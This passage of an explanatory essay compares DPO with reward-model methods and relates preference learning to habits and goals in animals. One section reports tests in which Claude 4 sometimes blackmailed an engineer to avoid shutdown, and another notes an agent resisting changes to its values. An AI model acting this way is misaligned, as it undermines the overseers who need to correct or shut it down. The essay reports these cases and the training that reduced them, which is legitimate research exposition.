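In experiments on summaries, Swamy and colleagues also found that separate reward models judge better than DPO policies, but they explain the gap differently. They added an intermediate judge, a policy trained on the same pairs without a reference policy and scored by its log-probabilities alone. On held-out pairs, the separate reward model was the most accurate, followed by the intermediate judge and then the DPO policy. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many summaries.

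They again explain this by saying that judging is easier to learn than writing. In a maze, for example, a model can learn which routes are good from people's preference for routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall. Learning the best policy directly requires evidence about which way to turn in every cell. Training a reward model first narrows the search to policies that follow from a simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all possible policies.

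Judging summaries seems to be simpler than writing them. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one was no better. They also tested rival explanations for why policies trained on fresh samples, ranked by a reward model, beat ordinary DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the results, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make training easier. Fresh samples also improved a policy that had finished DPO even when all the original pairs came from a single model, so the advantage didn't depend on the variety of the human comparisons.

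The poor rankings don't seem to arise because DPO trains one model to both score answers and write them. Under that explanation, scoring should suffer when good answers are hard to write, because the policy must become more likely to write the answers it scores highly. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained both an implicit reward and a separate reward model, starting from a model with 1 billion parameters, to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the separate reward model 98.0%, even though the policy behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes when asked to write its own.

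A policy can rank answers accurately and still rarely produce a correct one, because the implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, not how high that probability is. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 2 and β = 1, if the reference policy finds a correct route once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may find one only about seven times in a billion.

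The experiment counts against the idea that the implicit reward ranks badly because the policy has to learn to write. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' account of why policies trained with a reward model turn out better. But Swamy and colleagues also use that account to explain the difference in ranking accuracy, and the two teams disagree about that explanation. Razin and colleagues' theorem shows what a policy can do, which may differ from what training usually produces, and their experiment covers one artificial task.

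Razin and colleagues suggest that dependence on particular words may also make DPO policies worse at writing. Two of Swamy and colleagues' tests, in which the reward model's advantage all but disappeared, help to compare this explanation with their own. Both explanations fit the test that rewarded word overlap, because relying on particular words does no harm when the reward counts overlapping words. Dependence on particular words has more trouble explaining the test with two-word summaries, since even a two-word summary of a new post can contain words that never appeared in training. Both causes could be at work, since the results on writing favor Swamy and colleagues' explanation and the results on paraphrases favor Razin and colleagues'.

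### From ranking answers to giving them

The policy that recognized correct routes but never wrote one shows that ranking accuracy may reveal little about behavior. A policy can also behave well and rank badly. In the invented example, the trained policy can't rank "Sure" above "Never", but with more training it would answer "Yes" nearly every time, so its users would have no reason to notice the ranking error.

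Bad rankings do affect behavior when developers use them to label new training data. Lin and colleagues tested this by training a 2-billion-parameter model for two more rounds after DPO. In each round, the model wrote new answers, and either the implicit reward or a separate reward model ranked them. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9% before DPO and 10.1% after it. The extra rounds raised it to 13.9% with the separate reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward. The separate reward model had this advantage on unfamiliar material, since the new answers came from a changing model and the new prompts from a different collection.

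A more direct way to study behavior is to change an agent's surroundings and watch what it does. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, did this with agents trained by reinforcement learning in simple mazes. In one maze, a green or purple signal appears only at the start. The agent can remember the signal and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. It earns 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step.

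In an experiment by Suau and colleagues, an agent in a maze learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Once it did this reliably, it could choose the correct goal from its position alone, without using the signal. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slide from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, the algorithm commonly used for RLHF, could no longer choose the correct goal. They had seen the signal but had learned to ignore it. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy creates the misleading link between its position and the correct goal.

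Practice made these agents less flexible. At first they improved in both the ordinary maze and the icy one. After they had settled on fixed routes, their scores fell in the icy maze but stayed high in the ordinary one. This only partly resembles the effect of overtraining on Adams's rats, because the maze experiment didn't change what either goal was worth. An agent that planned ahead would also go wrong if it inferred the signal from its position, much like the rat in Garrett, Allan and Daw's account that plans correctly from a false belief.

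The loss of flexibility depended on the variety of the training data. DQN, an algorithm that learns action values from a store of past experience, coped with the ice throughout when the store held 100,000 experiences. When it held only the latest 10,000, nearly all from the same few routes, performance on the ice declined. Having the DQN agent keep taking random actions 10% of the time prevented the decline even with the small store. Random actions also protected the PPO agents in this maze, but not in another where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door. Both algorithms are model-free, so planning can't explain the difference.

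Standard DPO is less exposed to policy confounding than RLHF with PPO because it learns from a fixed set of pairs instead of the current policy's outputs. A fixed set can still contain misleading patterns, such as longer answers winning more often. Suau and colleagues used only small grid mazes and leave open how much policy confounding occurs in more realistic settings.

### Examples and reasons

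With language models, a changed environment may mean that a model trained to chat now has to act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure of this kind in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude 4's training in avoiding harm had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When testers put the model in fictional scenarios where it could use tools and act by itself, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had not covered such situations, and that in them the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, including stories about misbehaving AIs.

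The trained behavior depended partly on the AI's name. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The harm was the same whatever the name, so a model that acted only to prevent it should have behaved the same way.

Kutasov and colleagues tried training on cases like the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which the AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take the unethical option. This reduced the rate of misbehavior, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. They then generated better answers to the same kind of scenario by giving the model instructions about values, which they removed before training. These answers more often explained the ethical reasons for refusing, and training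 on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on another dataset produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In the dataset's conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model used no tools, and nobody threatened to shut it down. Claude had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, so discussing dilemmas was not enough to produce the same improvement.

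The difference was larger in separate audits that covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehavior in these audits, while training on advice produced the best overall result. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on the test can therefore stop the misbehavior it measures without removing the underlying tendency.

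The advice result rules out a narrow habit, because a link between requests for advice and ethical answers wouldn't by itself stop a model from blackmailing someone. But a broad tendency to weigh ethical considerations could also be a habit, and the experiments never changed which outcomes were worth pursuing, so the results don't establish that reasons produce goals and examples produce habits. It is also unclear whether the reasons were what carried over. The larger set of test-like cases apparently included ethical explanations too, yet training on it didn't help in the audits. The advice may have worked better because it covered more varied situations. Variety also helped when Kutasov and colleagues added tools to some of the training conversations. The tools weren't useful for the user's request, but adding them led to a small, significant improvement on the tests.

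These experiments are also only indirect evidence about DPO, because most of them trained the model to imitate example texts, without preference pairs. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts, but no comparison with DPO.

Training on documents about principles also affected behavior in situations the documents didn't specifically address. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. None of this material was specifically about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different sets of intended values, then gave them the same behavioral training. The models could still end up with different values. Examples of good behavior usually fit several principles, and what a model has learned beforehand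 can determine which one it applies to new cases.

Such successes haven't made alignment training reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment informed by work on models inside Anthropic, not the result of a single experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results for ten specific failures, including deception and flattery. AI agents searched for training methods that improved several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are compatible with Lindsey's judgment because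 Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. Their agents could check each attempted fix against several tests, but a developer trying to shape a model's whole character has no comparable set of tests.

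## What happens when the preferences themselves change?

There are three ways to adapt a finished model to a changed preference, such as that of the driver who no longer wants long answers. Developers can train the model on new comparisons in which drivers chose short answers. Someone can state the new preference in the prompt, for example by saying that the user is driving. Or a separate program can apply a new reward while the model writes, scoring each possible next word for brevity.

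| How the change arrives | What changes in the policy | Closest counterpart in animals |
|---|---|---|
| New preference pairs | Its weights | Relearning at the lever, which alters habits too |
| A statement in the prompt | Only its input | Revaluing an outcome, if the statement is about what the outcome is now worth |
| A new reward applied during writing | Nothing, because another program adjusts its probabilities | Revaluing an outcome, but outside the policy |

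A policy that changes after training on new preference pairs could be either habitual or goal-directed, because even a habit fades once every lever press brings disgusting food. Retraining experiments measure how well or how fast a policy relearns. To tell whether it is habitual or goal-directed, researchers have to test whether it adjusts before any retraining.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

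Developers may collect comparisons over months or years, so one dataset can mix old tastes with new ones. Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed non-stationary DPO, which discounts older pairs:

loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × (DPO's loss on the pair)

The sum runs over all pairs, t is the time step at which someone made the comparison, and T is the present. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.95, a pair from the latest step has a weight of 1 and a pair from 50 steps earlier has a weight of 0.08.

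Suppose preference pairs are spread evenly over 100 time steps. Every pair from the first 80 steps favors A, and every pair from the last 20 favors B. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives each response half the time, ordinary DPO trains the policy to give A 80% of the time. With γ at 0.95, the pairs from the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, so the policy gives A 35% of the time.

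Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, opinions on global issues drifted over 100 steps from typical American answers to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of the final country's preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other experiments, the preferences switched suddenly from one automatic judge's to another's. Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and the judges disagreed on most pairs. The two methods did equally well when the preferences had not changed.

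The team also added the time step to each prompt, which made no meaningful difference. This doesn't show that the policy would ignore news about people's tastes, because a time step doesn't describe what people now want.

Learning a changing preference takes more data, at least according to the guarantees that Son and colleagues prove for a simple class of policies. If the total amount of drift stays fixed, halving the bound on the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much for standard methods when preferences never change. The developer also has to choose γ. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues set it with a formula that uses the date of the change, which a developer may not know.

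All these experiments train a policy once on a dated record and then test how it ranks answers. They don't measure how fast a finished policy reverses, let alone whether it adjusts before retraining.

Methods that protect DPO against labeling errors could slow its response to a real change in preferences. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a way to reduce the influence of suspicious labels or reverse them. In simulations with deliberately flipped labels, one setting reversed between 27% and 85% of them, depending on how clear-cut they were. Flipped labels lowered ordinary DPO's win rate against a copy trained on clean labels from 50% to 34.5% in the worst case. But just after people's tastes change, the new comparisons are also a minority that conflicts with the rest, so such a method might reverse their labels too.

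New comparisons can also change a policy's behavior where the preferences haven't changed. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy that has only one adjustable number. When each pair of responses appeared ten times in the data, the policy trained with DPO gave the best response 48% of the time. When one pair appeared 50 times and the others five times each, this fell to 21%, although the rewards were the same. A real network is far more flexible, but a large batch of comparisons about one kind of answer could have a similar, milder effect.

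### Learning from a family of reward models

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, put a reward model back into the process without using reinforcement learning. They first train the reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy until its implicit rewards reproduce the reward model's scores. This second step is called distillation. For two responses to the same prompt, the loss is

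loss = ((r(A) − r(B)) − (implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B))²

If the reward model scores response A 2 points above response B, the distillation loss reaches zero when the implicit rewards also differ by 2. In ordinary DPO, when every label favors A, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Distillation also needs no human labels for the pairs it uses. The developer can compute all the scores in advance, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training.

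A single reward model may be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also distill from a family of them. For each small batch of examples, training moves the policy toward whichever reward model its implicit rewards already match best. A penalty keeps the policy from abandoning responses that the reference policy would give. They aim for a policy that improves on the reference policy even when scored by the least favorable reward model in the family.

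They tested this on summaries with a misleading link between length and preference. An automatic judge relabeled all the comparisons so that they could later score the policies by the same standard. They then selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Each of the five reward models in the family was trained on a set with a different proportion of wins for longer summaries.

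When longer summaries won at most half the time, every version of distillation beat DPO, and distilling from the family of reward models usually did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling from a single reward model did best. On helpfulness data with no deliberate skew, the family-trained policy had a small advantage over DPO, with another automatic judge preferring its answers in 49.7% of comparisons and DPO's in 46.9%.

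The family seems to have helped by offsetting the skew. When the training data favored short summaries, the best match for the policy was often a reward model whose data had favored long ones. But the team knew that length was the problem and built the family around it. The judge's preferences also stayed the same, so the experiment shows how to learn a fixed preference from misleading data, not how a policy responds when the preference changes.

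A family like this could still be useful after a real change in preferences. A developer who learned that people now want shorter answers could choose the member that favors them and distill it into the policy. This wouldn't require new labels, but the policy would still need training. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a correction with the same two stages, which first weakens the influence of particular comparisons on the reward model by running their training in reverse, then fine-tunes the policy.

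### How much training does a reversal take?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison of methods with and without a reward model. They generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts on topics such as immigration and the death penalty, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and trained models to prefer either the supporting or the opposing answers. To test the effect, they had the models answer 550 other questions and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Unlike ranking accuracy, this measures what the models write.

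The results depended heavily on the starting model. The table gives the average rise in opposed answers over 11 topics after training to oppose. Both starting models are versions of Llama 3 3B that learned by imitating example answers. One imitated WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations with mostly neutral answers, and the other imitated Alpaca, a set of generated answers that are mostly supportive.

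| Examples the starting model had imitated | Reward model and PPO | DPO | Topics on which DPO caused the larger rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, mostly neutral | 5 points | 49 points | 11 of 11 |
| Alpaca, mostly supportive | 36 points | 27 points | 3 of 11 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves earlier values because it penalizes movement away from the reference policy. The WildChat results fit this explanation, and they found that weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. But the penalty alone doesn't explain why PPO caused the larger shift on most topics when training started from the Alpaca model. That case is also closer to a reversal, since the Alpaca model had leaned the other way.

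They also measured how quickly a stance neared its peak, as a fraction of training. In the model first trained on WildChat, opposition to immigration neared its peak after 56% of training with DPO and 90% with PPO. In the model first trained on Alpaca, it took 34% with both. These fractions measure when a change leveled off within one training run, but not how many new comparisons a reversal needs. The models had learned their original stances by imitation, so the experiment didn't reverse a preference that DPO had taught.

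Ordinary preference data hardly changed the models' stances, whichever method the team used. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets usually take similar positions and differ more in style. A developer could therefore add many new comparisons without changing a preference if the comparisons don't contrast the old preference with the new one.

### Does the earlier behavior persist?

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one objective and then on another. For each objective, they measured the share of held-out pairs on which the trained policy favored the preferred answer more strongly than the original model did. A share of 50% means training had no overall effect.

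| First objective | Second objective | Score on the first objective, before and after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| Following instructions | Honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% |

Much of the first preference survived, although the second stage included none of the first stage's pairs. Where both objectives rewarded similar answers, the second stage strengthened the first preference. But none of these objectives is the reverse of another. If the first stage rewarded long answers and the second rewarded short ones, much less of the first preference might survive.

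Bhandari and colleagues also found that, in all eight experiments, the second stage changed the weights in a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the first stage's changes. They interpret this as a sign that later training moves "sideways" rather than directly undoing earlier training, though they call the evidence suggestive. It is weak evidence, because training adjusted about 84 million parameters, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. The changes were also almost perpendicular for instruction following and honesty, which clearly helped each other. Since the measurement didn't detect that strong agreement, it could also fail to detect opposition.

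There is also evidence that behavior from before fine-tuning can return. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "elasticity" to mean a model's tendency to move back, under further training, toward what it learned from its original, much larger body of text. They fine-tuned models toward one kind of writing, such as positive film reviews, and then toward the opposite. Models with more training in the first direction started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster during the opposite training before the decline slowed. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more original training.

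A model with a higher score has further to fall, so a fast fall doesn't prove that the old behavior survived intact. These experiments used imitation rather than preference pairs. They measure how quickly training changes a model, but a habit and a goal-directed action could both come back quickly under retraining.

Keeping an earlier preference can be a success or a failure. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how models can continue learning, distinguishes forgetting from conflict between old and new values. Forgetting a fact that is still true is plainly a failure. When tastes change, someone has to decide whether the new preference replaces the old one or applies only in some situations or to some people. The driver's dislike of long answers, for instance, should end with the drive, so retraining the weights is a poor way to handle such a preference.

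### Stating the preference in the prompt

A new preference stated in the prompt can change the next answer, so the model can't be relearning in the ordinary sense. The change can still be a trained response to a cue, as with word limits.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, trained a model called Janus to follow preferences stated at the start of its prompt. They took about 66,000 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo write three preference statements for each, with an answer to suit each statement. For example, one statement describes a programming tutor who should show several ways to solve a problem to students who know the basics. Janus is a version of Mistral 7B trained to imitate the resulting 197,000 answers.

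The test used 921 combinations of ordinary instructions and new preference statements. Human judges rated Janus's answers as good as or better than those of Mistral's own chat version 75.2% of the time. The figure was 72.4% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% against GPT-4. Janus also did better than some comparable models on tests of general helpfulness, so part of its lead may come from writing better answers regardless of the stated preference.

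Lee and colleagues also trained versions with preference pairs, including one with DPO. In each pair, the preferred answer suited the statement in the prompt, while the rejected answer suited a different statement about the same instruction. A policy that always favors one style can't fit such data well, so the policy has to use the statement.

Success with new statements rules out the possibility that the policy simply learned to link each training statement to its answer. But the test statements came from a similar process to the training ones, and many describe the answer the user wants. For example, "show several ways to solve the problem" specifies an action rather than the value of an outcome, as a word limit does.

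*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) uses statements that are closer to revaluing an outcome. In one, the user says they are sensitive to caffeine but need an energy boost in the mornings. The statement doesn't mention coffee, so the model has to infer how coffee would affect this user. But avoiding coffee would be evidence against a habit only if earlier training had made the model more likely to recommend it.

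### Applying a new reward while the model writes

Reward-guided decoding leaves the policy's weights alone and changes how the next token is drawn. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a version for models that answer questions about images, and the same steps work for text. A small reward model, which is itself a language model trained on preferences, runs beside a large one with fixed weights. At each step:

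1. Both models read the prompt and the answer so far.
2. Each assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The program multiplies the large model's probability, π, by a power of the reward model's probability, πr.
4. It rescales the products so that they add up to 1, draws a token, and adds it to the answer.

The rule is

new probability of a token ∝ π(token) × πr(token)^λ

where λ sets the strength of the reward. Suppose an answer to the driver has reached a point where it could stop or continue. The large model stops with a probability of 20%, while a reward model trained on short answers gives stopping 90%. With λ at 1, the products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for stopping and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for continuing, so the answer stops 69% of the time. With λ at 2 it stops 95% of the time, and with λ at 0 the large model's original 20% returns.

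Using a reward model during decoding takes less training compute than retraining the policy, but it adds compute to every answer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating takes two. Training a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of retraining a policy with 70 billion, therefore cuts training compute by 90%. Running the reward model then adds about 10% to the compute for every generated token. On these assumptions, the extra compute exceeds the saving once the system has generated about 27 tokens for every token of training data. With 10 million training tokens, this happens after roughly 900,000 answers of 300 tokens each. Decoding with a reward model therefore takes less total compute for one person's preference or a temporary one, while retraining takes less for a lasting change in a widely used model.

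The old policy can also limit what decoding achieves. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that methods which sample candidates and choose among them depend on the original model to produce good ones. Multiplying probabilities has a similar weakness. If earlier training has left the large model with a 1% chance of stopping, the same reward model at λ = 1 raises this to only 8%. Raising λ to 3 brings it to 88%, but also amplifies any errors in the reward model.

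How quickly such a system adjusts depends on where the new reward comes from. If developers have to train the small model on new comparisons, the relearning has only moved from one network to another. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) avoids this by starting from a written principle and computing a reward, r, from the model's own token probabilities. The rule has the same form as the formula for the best policy, applied one token at a time:

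new probability of a token = π(token) × e^(r/β) / Z

Here Z sums over the possible next tokens, not over all possible answers, so the program can compute it. A new principle can change the next answer without any training.

A DPO policy can supply the reward as well. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) compares a DPO-trained model with the same model before DPO at each token, and uses the difference to steer the text. This needs both models and two passes per token. The method improved answers across several datasets, but gave mixed results with policies trained by PPO, which don't preserve the same gap in probabilities. It amplifies the preference that DPO learned, so if preferences reversed, a developer would again have to flip the sign.

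In all these methods, the combined system adjusts immediately, while the policy contributes the same probabilities as before. If someone switches the scorer off, the driver gets long answers again. Fast adjustment by such a system is therefore not evidence that the policy itself acts from a goal.

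## Can a policy with no reward model act from goals?

To shorten its answers for the driver without help from an outside program, a policy's network would have to predict what a long answer leads to and work out from the prompt what that outcome is now worth. DPO neither builds in these abilities nor rules them out. AI safety researchers have argued about whether training without a planner can produce goals, and several teams have looked for planning in networks trained that way.

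### Valuing the reward or valuing what earns it

In 2022, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't normally make an agent value reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action. Those computations were about trash, so the trained robot deals with trash and has no reason to seize the button. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting the reward with the task undone over completing the task for no reward. Training does favor agents that earn a lot of reward, but it equally favors anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red objects when an agent earns reward only by reaching the one red object in a room.

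Turner's argument is about what an agent values, not whether it acts from habit or from a goal. Some of his examples are habits in the psychological sense, such as a robot's rule to grab trash near the center of its view. Elsewhere in the essay, an intelligent robot declines to press its own button because it foresees that doing so would change it and leave less trash put away. That robot chooses an action for its expected outcome, so a policy can be goal-directed without valuing reward. The lack of a reward model therefore doesn't show that a policy lacks goals.

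Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, objected in the comments that a system that understands the world well will get more reward in training by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually select for seeking reward. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that reward and task completion may coincide in the early examples. An agent that came to value completing the task could then avoid experiences that would change what it values. Christiano thought this would require reward to match task completion almost perfectly. Lukas Finnveden added a case close to preference training, in which a model trained on human feedback can nearly always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate highest.

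DPO has no reward signal for the model to take control of, but Finnveden's point still applies to its preference labels. If people sometimes choose an answer because it is long or flattering, a policy that predicts their choices fits the data better than one that aims only to be useful. But a policy with a simple tendency toward length and flattery also fits those labels, without predicting anyone's reaction. Preference training could therefore favor a goal of winning approval, but the objection doesn't show that it usually produces one.

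Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free methods such as PPO. Turner also writes that updates from a loss shape a network in much the same way, which would cover DPO. But the essay doesn't analyze training that starts from a language model, as DPO always does. Such a model may already contain computations about what people want, which preference training could strengthen.

### Does a goal require a model of the world?

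In *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020), Adam Shimi asks whether goal-directed behavior is simply what model-based learning produces, a question prompted by a textbook comparison of model-free learning with habits. Shimi borrows an example from Rohin Shah in which one program plays tic-tac-toe by working out the consequences of each move from the rules, while another looks up every move in a giant table. They play identically, but only the first seems to have a goal. Changing the value of an outcome would make them play differently. If three in a row now lost the game, the first program would change its moves at once, while the second would keep making the same moves as before.

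A reader replied that powerful model-free systems also seem goal-directed, citing OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play complex video games, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search switched off. The reader saw a smooth spectrum between habit and goal. When Shimi asked what role a model then plays, the reader described an agent that solves simple mazes by always following the right-hand wall. It seems somewhat goal-directed, although it's hard to find a model in it.

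These examples show skill, but they don't show sensitivity to the outcome's current value. If the maze's exit became worthless, the wall follower would still go there. The successor representation is a better counterexample to Shimi's equation, because it passes a devaluation test without planning step by step. The equation also fails in the other direction, since a planner that misjudges which rules apply can keep pursuing a devalued outcome. The idea of a spectrum is better supported, because psychologists also describe responses as lying between habitual and goal-directed control.

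In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes separates an agent's goals from its reward. Byrnes describes an agent with a model of the world and a learned estimate of how rewarding each prospect is. The agent can't look up the true reward in advance, so it plans with these estimates, which Byrnes treats as its desires. When a reward differs from the estimate, a simple process adjusts the desires linked to whatever the agent was considering at the time. For example, someone might learn in childhood that candy is rewarding and discover years later that certain brain signals accompany the reward. By then, the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so no error remains to attach a desire to the brain signals.

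An objection Jacob Cannell raised in the discussion of Turner's essay also applies here. An agent that can predict how rewards will change can also predict the rewards themselves, and Cannell expects any sensible model-based agent to pursue the larger reward. Byrnes's agent does choose what it predicts will be most rewarding. The disagreement is over whether the agent learns to associate that prediction with the reward signal or with the things that usually bring it. Byrnes thinks either can happen, depending partly on what the agent learned to predict first.

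Byrnes also describes a mechanism that would pass a devaluation test. In this account, the brain learns to predict several consequences of a plan, such as eating a lot of food. A separate part of the brain then sets how much each consequence counts, adding points for food when the animal is hungry and subtracting them when it is full. A full animal can therefore reject a plan that it has always carried out, without trying the plan again. DPO doesn't build this mechanism into a policy. According to Byrnes, planning may or may not arise in a model-free agent, depending on the details of its network, so finding out requires studying trained networks.

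### Networks that learn how to learn

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, used model-free training to produce a network that behaved like a planner. They tested it on a version of the two-step task. Action 1 led to place X 75% of the time and to place Y 25% of the time, and action 2 did the reverse. One place gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The better place varied at random between episodes of ten trials, while the transition probabilities stayed the same. An agent that always took the same action would get a reward only half the time on average, so the network could do better only by using what had happened earlier in the episode.

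The network was recurrent, so it carried activations from one step to the next as a kind of memory. At each step, its input included its last action and the reward that followed. A model-free algorithm trained the weights using prediction errors. The team then froze the weights and tested the network on new episodes, so any further learning had to happen in the activations.

Suppose that in the first trial action 1 leads to Y, an unusual outcome, and Y gives a reward. The chance that Y is the better place rises from 50% to 90%. A planner would therefore switch to action 2, which now has a 66% chance of reward, compared with 34% for action 1. Model-free learning would favor repeating action 1. The trained network tended to switch, and its choices overall matched the model-based pattern. When the team removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance. The network had learned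 to use rewards in a very different way from the algorithm that trained it.

An overlapping team developed this into a theory of the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They proposed that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a second, faster learner, a process they call meta-reinforcement learning. To simulate this, they trained eight networks from different random starting points, each on 10,000 episodes of the two-step task. All eight then behaved in a model-based way with their weights frozen.

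The team also compared one network's prediction errors with those of a planner and a model-free learner. The planner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, and the part of the model-free learner's errors that didn't overlap with the planner's accounted for essentially none. A system like this network would help to explain why activity in people's ventral striatum reflects model-based predictions, even if the signal serves to drive model-free learning.

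Another of their simulations comes closer to outcome devaluation. Only one of two targets gave a reward at a time, and which one did sometimes switched without warning. After one target's reward changed, the network also changed its prediction for the other before trying it again, which a cached value can't do. But the network had trained on this kind of reversal for 100,000 episodes, and one target's outcome always revealed the other's, so it may have learned only what this particular signal meant.

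A language model in ordinary use has fixed weights, like these networks at test time. The simulations show that a network's preferences can change even when its weights don't, as long as it learned during training to use information about current rewards.

### A habit that looks like planning

A simple habit can imitate planning on the two-step task. Suppose the left button usually leads to a pink screen and the right button usually leads to a blue one. An agent could follow two rules:

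- After a win on pink or a loss on blue, press left.
- After a win on blue or a loss on pink, press right.

These rules link what the agent has just seen to a response, and they contain no prediction of where either button leads. Yet they produce the same choices as planning, including switching buttons after a win that followed a rare transition. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their results could be interpreted in other ways. In 2018, they ruled out one model-free explanation by examining the influence of rewards from several trials back, but the transitions in their task still never changed.

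In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) therefore let the transitions change as well. On each trial, the two first-stage actions had a 5% chance of swapping destinations. An extra input indicated the current arrangement, but the network had to learn what this input meant. If pink is rewarded 90% of the time, blue is rewarded 10% of the time and the left button leads to pink 80% of the time, pressing left is rewarded 74% of the time. After a swap, pressing left is rewarded only 26% of the time, but an agent that ignored the extra input would still press left whenever the last trial favored pink.

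Moskovitz and colleagues trained two networks together. A control network chose the actions, while a default network learned to imitate it. Noise in the default network's weights kept that network simple. Together, the networks maximized

average reward − λ × (complexity of the default policy + divergence of the control policy from it)

where λ sets the strength of the penalties. The divergence term resembles the penalty that RLHF and DPO place on moving away from the reference policy. In ordinary DPO the reference policy stays fixed, whereas here the default policy kept absorbing what the control policy did most often.

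With suitable penalties, the control policy showed the model-based pattern and the default policy showed the model-free one. Disabling the control network shifted behavior away from the model-based pattern. In most of the settings tested, however, the agent showed a mixture of the two patterns, as people often do.

A similar division appeared in a navigation task with two possible destinations. A cue showed where to go, and one destination was correct in 90% of training episodes. The intact agent followed the cue to the rarer destination, but with the control network disabled, it ignored the cue and went to the usual one. In a simulation of lever pressing, the longer the agent had trained, the longer it kept pressing after the reward stopped. Disabling the default network weakened this effect, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes overtrained rats more flexible. A single training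 process can therefore produce both habitual and flexible control in the same agent.

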